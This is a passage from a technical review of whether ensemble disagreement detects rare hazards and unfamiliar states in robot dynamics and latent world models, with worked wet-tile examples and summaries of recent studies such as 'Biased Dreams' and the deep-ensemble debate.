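When members share most of their layers, as in RWM-U, adding members cannot restore a warning sign that the shared layers have discarded. Separate networks can also agree if their architecture favours one kind of function. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which represent a system as linked nodes and compute each node's prediction partly from its neighbours. They trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets, starting each network from different random weights.

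One task was to infer traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 (lower is better), barely better than the 2.51 of a single network. A baseline that predicted the same Gaussian everywhere scored 1.37. A Bayesian version of the network scored 1.32, so the architecture could produce useful uncertainty estimates.

The ensembles generally beat the constant baseline on the other datasets, but they were only slightly better than a single network. They raised the likelihood of the test outcomes by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% on standard image benchmarks. In regression, most of the gain came from averaging the mean predictions. Ten members gave almost the same results as five.

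When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, the resulting network generally performed worse than a single member. The members had therefore learned different weights that computed nearly the same function.

The researchers link this to smoothing. Every member fits the measured nodes, so the members agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members can't differ much at nearby unmeasured nodes. When they fit the measured values exactly, the bound is

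$$V\leq\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

V is the variance among members, summed over all nodes. A prediction's roughness is the sum of squared differences between its values at linked nodes. ρ is a limit on the members' average roughness, and E_min is the lowest roughness that fits the measured values. λ is larger when the unmeasured nodes are better connected to measured ones.

For example, suppose there are three tiles in a row, and the robot's height change is known to be 0 mm on the outer two and unknown on the middle one. Then E_min is 0 and λ is 2. If the average roughness is at most 200 mm², the variance on the middle tile is at most 100 mm², so the standard deviation is at most 10 mm. A typical member therefore cannot predict a drop of 1,000 mm there, even though a slippery tile can lie between two dry ones.

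The bound covers predictions for unmeasured nodes of a graph that also contains the training nodes, so it does not directly apply to a dynamics model that receives a new state at every step. It also assumes that the predictions are smooth, which training does not guarantee. Even so, it shows how an architecture that suits most of the data can prevent every member from predicting an isolated hazard.

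### Large networks that behave like ensembles

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose an engineer trains many networks whose predictions for a wet tile have a variance of 3,200 mm², as in the earlier example with means of 0, ±40 and ±80 mm. If the engineer sorts the networks into groups of 64 and treats each group's average as one member, the variance between the groups is only

$$\frac{3{,}200}{64}=50\text{ mm}^2$$

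The standard deviation has dropped from 57 to 7 mm, although the engineer knows no more about wet tiles than before. The group averages hide the remaining 3,150 mm² of variance, which is disagreement within the groups.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proves the general version for whole predicted distributions. As each group of networks grows, its average prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce, so the groups converge on the same prediction and the disagreement between them tends to zero. The total disagreement among individual networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. This total does not vanish, but almost all of it ends up within the groups.

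Random forests show the same effect without neural networks. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Kirsch fitted ensembles of ten forests to four noisy points from a sine curve, and increased the number of trees in each forest from 1 to 64. Disagreement among the forests fell steadily, especially between the training points, where the data constrained the predictions least.

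Kirsch suggests that a very wide neural network may itself work like an ensemble, because its layers average the outputs of many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch supports this hypothesis with experiments but doesn't prove it.

In one experiment, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on images of handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell, including on unfamiliar images of clothing. Disagreement still separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, with an AUROC of 0.842 at eight times the original width, up from 0.824 at the original width. Over the same range, the average difference in disagreement between the two kinds of image fell from 0.188 to 0.144.

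An engineer who kept a small model's alarm threshold could therefore miss a wet tile with a larger model. Resetting the threshold to the larger model's usual level of disagreement might solve the problem, as long as unfamiliar inputs still cause more disagreement than familiar ones, which is not always the case. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, the groups gradually became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

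If a fall occurs once in the data and each ensemble member is a group of 64 bootstrapped networks, about 40 networks in every group will have trained on the fall, so the groups will nearly agree about it. If each member is instead one wide network with its own bootstrap sample, any averaging inside it uses only that sample. Some samples can still lack the fall, so members can still disagree about it.

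Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks. With suitable starting weights and learning rates, such networks all learn the same function from the same data. Kirsch calls the link to real networks speculative. The starting weights matter because networks that start with large random outputs can keep some of their initial differences where they have no data.

### Training that leads every member to one answer

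Longer or better training can also remove disagreement that the members should keep. Suppose the wet tiles in a building are either all slippery or all safe, with equal probability. The robot falls on 90% of its steps on slippery tiles and 10% of its steps on safe ones. Its records from the dry floor look the same in both kinds of building.

Before the first wet step, an ideal reasoner would put the risk of a fall at 50% but would know that the true risk is either 10% or 90%. An ensemble could represent this if half its members predicted 10% and half predicted 90%. If every member predicted 50% instead, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

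Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a construction with this structure. All the data come from one region, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. The question is about a second region, where a hidden bit sets the probability of an outcome at 10% or 90%. The data contain no information about the bit, however many examples there are. By the standard information measure, the epistemic uncertainty is

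$$\log 2-h(0.1)=0.368\text{ nats}$$

where h(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%, and a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement tends to zero in this problem, while the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368, under three assumptions:

1. The networks can represent the ideal reasoner's prediction, and that prediction is the only one with the lowest average log loss over the possible problems.
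2. With enough training, every member approaches it, whatever its random seed.
3. The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the members' predictions and is zero when they are identical.

Under these assumptions, every member approaches the same prediction, so a continuous measure of their differences approaches zero. The variance of the members' means satisfies the third assumption when there are finitely many possible outcomes, such as "fall" and "no fall".

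The first assumption applies only when the network trains on many versions of the problem and learns the answer in each. An engineer might use a simulator to create thousands of buildings, half with slippery tiles and half with safe ones. Predicting 50% before the robot's first wet step then gives the lowest average loss, so every well-trained member learns to do it.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights, so it is not evidence that stopping early gives the right answer.

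Each member predicts a 50% risk, so a planner that uses the predicted risk would still avoid the wet tiles. The failure affects a planner that uses disagreement to decide where to be cautious or what data to collect. It would treat the 50% as pure chance, although a few steps on the wet tiles would show which kind of building the robot is in.

Standard calibration tests would not reveal the problem either. Across all the simulated buildings, the robot falls on half of its first wet steps, so a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated. More data from the dry floor would not help, because it contains no information about the tiles.

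A few steps on wet tiles in the data reduce uncertainty only slowly. Young derives a lower bound on the uncertainty that remains when a small share of examples comes from the informative region. If 1 step in 1,000 is on wet tiles, an ideal reasoner still has, on average, at least a quarter of its original uncertainty after about 780 steps. A collapsed ensemble could show almost no uncertainty from the start.

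### Disagreement that depends on the starting weights

An ensemble that trains once on a single record is in a different situation, because the data do not determine one best prediction for unfamiliar inputs. Young analyses this case with linear models that have more weights than training examples. Each model starts from random weights with standard deviation α and trains until it fits the data exactly. For an unfamiliar input x, the variance among the members is

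$$\alpha^2\lVert P x\rVert^2$$

where Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. Training never changes the weights on that part, so each member keeps its starting values there.

For the unused weight on the robot's wetness sensor, for example, the engineer's choice of starting weights sets how much the members disagree on the first wet tile. They will differ by 10 mm if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 10 mm per unit of sensor reading, and by 1 mm if it is 1 mm per unit.

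Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples. The measured variance differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9% across a wide range of starting scales.

Young concludes from this that disagreement depends on the optimiser's settings rather than on epistemic uncertainty. The formula supports that conclusion for the size of the disagreement, but not for how it ranks inputs. If the prior over the true weights has standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is then wrong by the same factor, (α/τ)², for every input, so it still ranks all unfamiliar inputs correctly. Disagreement can therefore detect novelty even in Young's example, provided the engineer does not interpret it as a distance in millimetres.

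### Errors that all members share

Disagreement between members does not reveal an error that they all make. This happens when the model class cannot represent the truth, as with the straight lines fitted to walking speed or the single Gaussians used for the dry floor.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that flexible networks share errors too. Methods such as weight decay and early stopping keep a network from fitting random fluctuations in the data, but they can also keep it from learning a real, sharp change. All the members then smooth over the change in the same way.

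The shared error does not disappear from the model's output. When the network fits a Gaussian by likelihood, its predicted variance tends toward

$$(\text{true mean}-\text{predicted mean})^2+\text{true noise variance}$$

Suppose the robot drops by an average of 30 mm at the edge of a ramp, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and every member predicts a mean drop of 0 mm. Each member's predicted variance becomes 30² + 10² = 1,000 mm². The members agree on the mean, and their error is included in the predicted noise. With more data they agree more closely, unless the added data lets them learn the ramp. If the data contains no transitions at the edge, the predicted noise gives no warning either.

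Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on a synthetic curve. The left side is hard to learn but almost free of noise, and the right side is simple but noisy. On the left, a ten-member ensemble missed the true curve and overestimated the noise, but its members still disagreed little.

They also measured how much the predictions ought to vary by drawing 20 new datasets from the known source and training 10 networks with different random seeds on each. They call the distribution of all 200 networks' predictions a reference distribution. Its variance includes the effects of the data and the random seed but not error that all the networks share, so even a method that matches it can be overconfident.

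The table compares this reference variance with eight methods' estimates of epistemic variance. The evidential network predicts its own epistemic uncertainty in one pass, and the last three methods approximate a probability distribution over a network's weights.

| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
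| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

Both kinds of ensemble gave estimates well below the reference. The researchers write that all the methods fell below it, but their averages show three methods above it with 100 examples and two with 500. Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo far exceeded it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to the models' failure to learn the curve, so a larger estimate is not necessarily better.

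The bootstrap did not close the gap, although it is meant to imitate new datasets. It can only reuse existing examples, and in this test each member received a sample of 60% of the data. For safety-critical uses, the researchers recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking separately for shared error.

### The case for deep ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that an ensemble which varies only the random seed captures most of the epistemic uncertainty, although these results might suggest otherwise. They begin with a version of the bootstrap that gives each training example a random weight, retrains the model and measures how much the predictions change. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

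They then split the estimate into two parts, one from reweighting the data and one from the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the seed, so its disagreement should correspond to the seed part.

Jain and Bates measured the parts by training an ensemble on each of several reweighted datasets, for four classification tasks. The second column gives the size of the data part relative to the seed part. The third compares the disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble with the seed part, and the last gives the rank correlation between the two.

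| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on every task, at roughly 65% to 83% of the total, and deep ensembles captured most of it. This held for datasets from 900 training images to more than a million. It helps explain why deep ensembles often work well, and it means that leaving out the bootstrap may do little harm on typical inputs.

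Jiménez and colleagues also found, in a synthetic experiment, that the random seed contributed more variance than the data at almost every point. They object that the ensemble still misses the variance due to the data. However, with 100 examples, their ensemble's average variance was only about a sixth of the reference. If the seed accounts for more than half of the variance, missing the data's contribution alone cannot explain so low a figure. Either the ensemble also missed some of the seed's contribution, or a few points with very large variance dominated the average.

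The proof behind the frequentist defence assumes that the model can represent the truth and that its parameters have one correct value, which training finds. If training always found the one best solution for a dataset, changing the seed would make no difference. But the experiments found that the seed accounted for the largest part of the variation, so real networks do not meet this condition, and the proof doesn't establish that their seed variation has the right size. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks and that the link to Bayesian uncertainty may weaken when data are scarce.

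The defence is fairly strong for a robot on its first wet tile, because the random seed makes the members differ there and an ordinary deep ensemble preserves that difference. The smaller part of the disagreement, which comes from changes in the training data, matters more for a fall that appears once in the record. Every member of an ordinary deep ensemble trains on that fall, so measuring how much the prediction depends on it requires changing the data. The average over thousands of photographs is weak evidence of the balance between the two parts for a single example like this.

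The weighted bootstrap that Jain and Bates used would preserve some of this information. Every member would train on the fall, but with a different weight. About 10% of members would give it less than a tenth of the normal weight and about 14% would give it more than twice the normal weight, so their predicted noise would differ accordingly.

Jain and Bates also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. That may be good advice for photographs, but if the training data contain no falls, a larger ensemble still has no examples of falls to learn from.

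### Restoring disagreement

The simplest remedy is to make the members independent. PETS does this by using separate networks, bootstrap samples and, under TS∞, separate rollouts. Singh compared separate networks with ones that share a trunk, and the results are direct evidence that separate networks help a dynamics model, though the comparison covered only ordinary walking. Independence also cannot remove an error that every network makes.

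Randomised prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018 for reinforcement learning, give each member a lasting source of variation. Each member is the sum of a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained so that the sum fits the data. Where there are plenty of data, the trained network cancels the effect of the fixed one. Elsewhere, the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different.

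Weight decay can erase the members' differences on the wetness sensor, but it doesn't affect the fixed networks, so the members still differ on the first wet tile. For the noiseless linear models that Young analysed, the method gives the exact Bayesian variance if the engineer draws the fixed weights from the Bayesian prior. Discussing Osband's work, Young similarly says that ensemble members can become samples from the correct distribution if their starting weights come from the prior and training preserves that connection.

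The right prior for a neural network is hard to know. Doubling the output of every fixed network doubles the spread in the linear case, even if the true uncertainty is no greater. An engineer could set the scale by leaving one surface, such as gravel, out of training and comparing the members' disagreement on it with their real errors. That would calibrate the ensemble for surfaces about as surprising as gravel, but not for one that makes the robot fall. On the dry floor, with no fall recorded, the trained networks would cancel the fixed ones and the members would agree again.

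Other methods reward the members for being different. A simple version subtracts λ times each member's squared distance from the ensemble average from its squared error. For a real next state s′ and N members, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\mu_i-s')^2-\lambda(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2\right]=(\bar\mu-s')^2+(1-\lambda)V$$

where V is the variance of the members' means. If λ is less than 1, the loss is lowest when the members agree completely. If λ is greater than 1, they can reduce the loss without limit by moving apart. Limited capacity and early stopping soften this result in real networks, but the formula shows how easily such a reward can do nothing or create arbitrary spread.

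Rewarding disagreement only on inputs outside the training data avoids a conflict with the recorded outcomes. But no data limit how far the predictions spread on those inputs, so the engineer has to set a limit, and that limit could make the members disagree equally about harmless and dangerous surfaces.

Diversity is more useful when the members represent different explanations that all fit the recorded data. After one fall at the edge of a tile, one member might model the fall as chance and another as an effect of the edge. Their predictions would differ the next time the robot's foot approached an edge, and a few more steps there could show which was right.

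Some evidence about rewarding diversity comes from Kirsch, who extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on handwritten digits by learning which weights each should keep. The objective rewarded accuracy and differences in which weights the networks kept. The ten networks disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble of the same width, and their disagreement detected unfamiliar images almost as well as that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But when Kirsch used total uncertainty as the detector, the original network did better than the ten extracted from it.

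Kirsch also tried a simpler method on large pretrained image classifiers, treating their predictions for different parts of an image as separate ensemble members. For one family of networks, disagreement was better overall at identifying images to reject than the original model's uncertainty, but calibration was worse. The results also varied with the architecture and the measure of uncertainty. An engineer who applied either method to a robot would still need to check the recovered disagreement against real errors on surfaces outside the robot's training data.

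## Does disagreement still work in latent world models?

Many robots perceive the world through cameras, and predicting every pixel of the next image takes a lot of computation. A latent world model instead compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. All the ensemble members rely on this same compressed description, so they can agree when they should not for another reason besides sharing most of their layers, as the members in RWM-U did.

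Experiments from 2026 suggest that disagreement in latent world models still flags a single unfamiliar step, but over a longer rollout it can return to normal while the prediction gets steadily worse.

### Encoding and predicting in the latent space

Agents of the Dreamer family use a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Its latent state has two parts. The network computes a memory h from the previous step, and it draws a random part z from a learned distribution. With o for the camera image and a for the action, the model is

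$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{posterior: } z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\qquad\qquad \text{prior: } z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t)$$

The posterior uses the current image, so it can be computed only for steps that have actually happened. The prior predicts z without the image. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state.

Training optimises the model to reconstruct images and predict rewards accurately, and it penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. The penalty trains the prior to predict the posterior, but it also pulls the posterior toward the prior, which makes the encoder less likely to keep details that are hard to predict. A 6 × 6 pixel patch of ice covers less than 1% of a 64 × 64 image, so omitting it barely harms the reconstruction, even if the ice determines whether the robot falls.

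Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts that start from the posterior state of a recorded step and continue using only the prior, without images to correct them.

### An ensemble beside the model

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of latent ensemble that later work still uses. Alongside the world model, Sekar and colleagues train five small networks that each predict the encoded features of the next image from the latent state and the action. Disagreement is the variance of the five predictions.

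In PETS, the ensemble members generate the rollout, whereas here the world model generates it and the members only score each step. Their disagreement therefore indicates how well the data support a one-step prediction from a given latent state, but not whether the real robot would be in that state.

The five networks minimise squared error, which amounts to predicting a Gaussian with a fixed variance. Sekar and colleagues point out that the networks' disagreement eventually falls to zero even where outcomes are random, because they all converge on the average outcome. That suits exploration, since an agent should not keep returning to a source of noise. But when the robot has fallen once in 1,000 steps on the dry floor, the networks can disagree only through the tiny difference between their means, because they do not predict a variance that could also differ.

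### The "Biased Dreams" experiment

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether one-step disagreement reflects the error that builds up over a whole latent rollout. They trained RSSM agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. Each task had five runs with different random seeds, each lasting a million environment steps. A variant whose random part consists of discrete categories, as in later versions of Dreamer, behaved similarly.

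Beside each world model they trained five one-step predictors of the next latent state. They measured disagreement with the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence.

From 1,000 random starting states per run, they collected 50-step rollouts of three kinds:

- Observed rollouts, in which the model receives the real image at every step and predicts only one step ahead.
- Imagined rollouts, in which the prior runs alone and the policy reacts to the predicted states, as in Dreamer's own training.
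- Replayed rollouts, in which the prior runs alone and the actions come from an observed rollout.

For each task and seed, the researchers chose ten familiar starting states, which had the lowest disagreement in the observed and imagined rollouts, and ten unfamiliar ones, which had the highest disagreement in the observed and replayed rollouts. They then ran ten new observed rollouts and ten new imagined rollouts from each state.

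Physical error was measured with an extra decoder trained to recover the body's position from the latent state. The error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted body positions and the real ones produced by running the predicted actions in the simulator. Adding the decoder had almost no effect on the agents' performance.

In the observed rollouts, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the large initial errors from unfamiliar starts shrank as new images arrived. In the imagined rollouts, error grew from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts, while in those from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

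Some fall in disagreement was expected, because the starting states were chosen as the most extreme of tens of thousands, and the states that follow an extreme one are usually less extreme. The stronger evidence is that physical error rose while disagreement fell, and that error also rose from familiar starts without any increase in disagreement.

### The attractor effect

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an attractor effect, in which predicted transitions pull a rollout toward latent regions that the training data cover well. The ensemble members agree there because they were trained on plenty of data from those regions, even though the real robot is in a different state.

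An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the walking robot's recorded tilts all lie within 5°, and its controller reduces each tilt by 20% per step. The model learns this rule and also applies it to a tilt of 20°. In reality, a tilt that large grows by 10% per step until the robot falls. The ensemble members' predictions differ by 5% of the predicted tilt.

| Step | Predicted tilt | Real tilt | Error | Disagreement |
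|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° | 20° | 0° | 1.0° |
| 5 | 6.6° | 32° | 26° | 0.33° |
| 10 | 2.1° | 52° | 50° | 0.11° |

By step 10 the predicted robot is walking normally, and disagreement is at its usual level for a tilt of 2°. The ensemble members correctly predict that a robot tilted by 2° will recover, but the real robot is no longer in that state.

This calculation does not depend on compression, so a model of joint angles could extrapolate in the same way. Berger and colleagues compared a latent model with a probabilistic ensemble that predicts a running robot's physical state. They projected each model's states onto a plane and drew the average direction of movement at each point. From an unfamiliar start, the ensemble's rollout became unstable and its disagreement was high, while the latent rollout joined the main flow of familiar states.

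The researchers call this part of their analysis qualitative and ask readers to treat it as "observations rather than definitive findings". It shows selected rollouts from the best run on each task, and the two models it compares were trained in different versions of the cheetah environment. The measurements of error and disagreement are firmer evidence that the two diverge, but they don't establish why. The researchers suspect the cause is how such models learn their latent space, and doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would solve the problem.

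### Predicted rewards can be too high

Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. The predictions were accurate in observed rollouts but systematically too high in imagined ones. The researchers suggest that the familiar regions coincide with successful behaviour. In the example, the model would predict the reward for steady walking while the real robot falls.

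Ordinary model exploitation could contribute as well. The overestimates also appeared in rollouts from random starts, so they are not specific to unfamiliar states.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) describes a latent driving model with the opposite bias, toward pessimism. The model predicted 512 recorded trajectories, each from its recorded starting point and actions. It gave too much probability to extreme negative rewards, which suggests that it overestimated collisions and departures from the road. Because the actions came from real driving, the policy could not steer these rollouts toward the model's errors, which may partly explain why they were not optimistic. Crashes could also be familiar to a model trained on many of them. Engineers therefore cannot assume that latent rollouts are always optimistic.

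### Where disagreement ranks errors

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested disagreement on the cheetah task in a different family of latent models, called PreJEPA. Five predictors, each trained from a different random initialization, share a fixed image encoder and predict its features after a sequence of actions.

The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the test situations came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08) when they came from random behaviour. Vakalis also varied the starting situation and the later actions independently, and found that the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's normal behaviour.

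Disagreement was therefore least informative where an engineer would most want a warning. However, the low correlation only concerns the ranking within the random data. Disagreement could still be higher on that data overall, and an alarm threshold could use that difference.

One possible remedy is to add a support score, which measures how far a situation lies from the training data. In PreJEPA, an equal mix of disagreement and support score raised the rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then applied this formula unchanged to two other kinds of latent model: TD-MPC2, which learns partly from rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without rewards.

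| Model | Disagreement | Combined score | Support score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combination did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default for ranking errors and advises engineers to retest any support correction on each new kind of model. These results also show that disagreement can rank errors well across a mix of ordinary and unusual situations, at least in TD-MPC2.

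The study's title refers to a different failure, in which a model represents the current situation correctly but mispredicts what an action will change. In PreJEPA, the predicted effects of short motor pulses on the cheetah's speed shrank almost to nothing. They explained at most 6% of the variation in the real effects, while the same method applied to the real later images explained about 39%. All five predictors had this fault. If a robot's model shrinks the effects of actions in this way, it predicts similar outcomes for a step toward a ledge and a step away from it, and the ensemble members may agree on both.

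PreJEPA's predictions moved toward the training data and away from the real trajectories, but they did not meet all the criteria for an attractor that Vakalis had set in advance. Vakalis does not use the effect to explain the results.

### The gap between posterior and prior

Disagreement can also fail to detect when the model loses information about a hazard it has already observed. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari et al., 2026) studied this in an RSSM trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. Despite its title, the paper measures a gap in information about obstacles, not in the amount of uncertainty.

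They trained a small network, or probe, to recognise from the latent state whether an obstacle was present. They applied it to 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, first to posterior states and then to prior states up to 15 steps into a rollout. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one predicted step and 0.71 after 15.

Disagreement among five prediction networks did not reveal the loss. Its AUROC for distinguishing obstacle sequences from clear ones was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, which is about chance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the five networks share a blind spot.

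The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Disagreement is meant to measure model uncertainty, not the presence of obstacles, and it could be low simply because the training data contained similar scenes. A direct test would compare disagreement with the error in the predicted obstacle. Still, disagreement would not have warned a planner that relied on it. The planner in this test rewarded disagreement to encourage exploration, so higher disagreement near obstacles would have made it favour plans that approached them.

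In the driving tests, the car avoided all nine obstacles on one route when the planner received their coordinates from the simulator, and none when the researchers removed that help. They removed six mechanisms at once, so the fading obstacle information may not be the only cause. The study also used only one trained model. The probe was trained only on posterior states, so some of its decline may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information, although Kwon and colleagues argue that a simple mismatch would not grow with every step.

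Vakalis found a related problem in DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. A simple readout could recover the quantities needed for the task from the parameters of the posterior distribution, but not from a random draw of z or from the memory h. The rollout continues from such draws, so useful information may be hard to read even from its first state.

### How a dangerous path can turn into a safe one

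Suppose the robot stands upright on the familiar dry floor, and the planner considers a path onto the wet tiles. If the prior draws the rollout back toward familiar states, the predicted robot may continue across a dry floor and never reach the wet tiles. The members then agree at every step, and the planner treats the path as safe, with a normal reward.

This is an inference, because Berger and colleagues measured errors in body position, not missed hazards, but it fits their finding that errors grew from familiar starting points while disagreement stayed low. It matters particularly for safety filters built on latent models, which need a warning before the robot acts.

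The substitution can also happen before the rollout begins. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. When such a model is shown an unfamiliar maze, it can reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with walls from a training maze. Ensemble members that receive this encoding will probably agree, because their input represents a familiar maze.

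Comparing the reconstruction with the camera image can expose this error, but future steps have no image to compare against. A planner can limit the error by using short rollouts and restarting from each new image, since new images reduced the errors in the "Biased Dreams" experiment.

How the planner summarises disagreement over a rollout also matters. In the tilting robot example, disagreement starts at 1.0° and averages 0.45° over the first ten predictions. A planner that uses the maximum keeps the warning, while one that uses the average or the last value may lose it. But if the rollout turns back before it reaches anything unfamiliar, disagreement is never high, so even the maximum gives no warning.

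### Evidence that latent disagreement helps

Latent disagreement has a better record as a guide to exploration. Sekar and colleagues rewarded an agent only for reaching states where the five predictors disagreed. They then trained policies for specific tasks in the resulting world model, without collecting more experience. On 20 control tasks with camera images as input, these policies performed almost as well as Dreamer, which had received the task rewards throughout.

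Mistakes matter less in exploration than in hazard detection. When an exploring agent reaches a state, it records what happens there and retrains the model, so a false alarm only wastes some time. The agent may come across a missed region later, but a robot that misses a hazard may not get another attempt.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement both as an exploration bonus and as a filter on the rollouts that train a DreamerV3 policy. The filter flags a predicted step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that rollout depth. It discards a rollout if it flags at least a quarter of the steps.

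On a simulated highway, this raised the average reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. Across six control tasks, it raised the average score from 457 to 608. On the highway, the bonus and the filter each helped when used alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that average disagreement increased with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks, which seems to conflict with "Biased Dreams". One likely reason is that their bonus trains the policy to seek out disagreement, so its rollouts head toward unfamiliar states. Their ensemble also predicts image features instead of the next latent state. But a rising average does not show that disagreement identifies the rollouts with the largest physical errors.

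The filter allows brief peaks so that it does not discard useful exploration. For example, a 20-step rollout with four flagged steps stays in the training data. If a rollout enters unfamiliar territory for three or four steps and an attractor then pulls it back, the policy will learn from the false recovery.

The crash results are less encouraging than the rewards. Crash intensity on the highway, where lower is better, rose from 2,449 with DreamerV3 to 3,064 with the new method. If the measure accumulates with distance, the two methods are about equal per metre, at 6.3 for DreamerV3 and 6.1 for the new method. Disagreement helped the agent drive farther, but these figures give little reason to think it made the driving safer.

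Hansen and Wang provide further evidence that a latent model's errors can be detected from its own outputs, although their signals do not come from an ensemble. One signal measures how much the same model's predictions vary when started from different samples of random noise. Another decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change. Over about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value.

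The researchers used the decoding signal to choose which experience to collect on ten new tasks. After 50 trajectories per task, the planner's normalised score was 0.325, compared with 0.228 using data from random actions and 0.362 using data from experts. They conclude that most such errors come from gaps in the data, and that collecting the right data can close those gaps. This works better for wet tiles, which a robot can visit on purpose, than for the rare fall on the dry floor.

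## Do Bayesian methods detect rare hazards better?

On the dry floor, the Bayesian reasoner in the second section did better than the ensemble because its model allowed for falls. Many Bayesian dynamics models don't allow for such outcomes because they use the same Gaussian noise as the ensembles. These models can give more controllable warnings in unfamiliar states, but they are no better than ensembles at detecting rare outcomes unless the engineer changes the noise model.

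### A posterior over models

A posterior assigns each candidate model a probability in light of the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's prior probability by the probability the model gives to the recorded transitions:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(s'_n\mid s_n,a_n,\theta)$$

Here θ is a candidate model, such as one setting of a network's weights, and D is the set of N transitions.

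Suppose an engineer considers only two models of the dry floor and initially finds them equally likely. In one the robot never falls, and in the other it falls on 1 step in 1,000. A record of 1,000 safe steps has a probability of 1 under the first model and 0.368 under the second. Their posterior probabilities are therefore 73% and 27%, and the average risk of a fall, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.027% per step.

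A neural network has too many possible weight settings to average their predictions exactly. *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to average the predictions of several networks whose weights are sampled from the posterior. An ensemble approximates a posterior to the extent that its members resemble such samples.

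Ordinary training finds the best-fitting model instead of sampling from the posterior. Five samples from the two-model posterior would include the model with falls 79% of the time. With ordinary training, all five ensemble members would be the model without falls, because it fits an accident-free record best.

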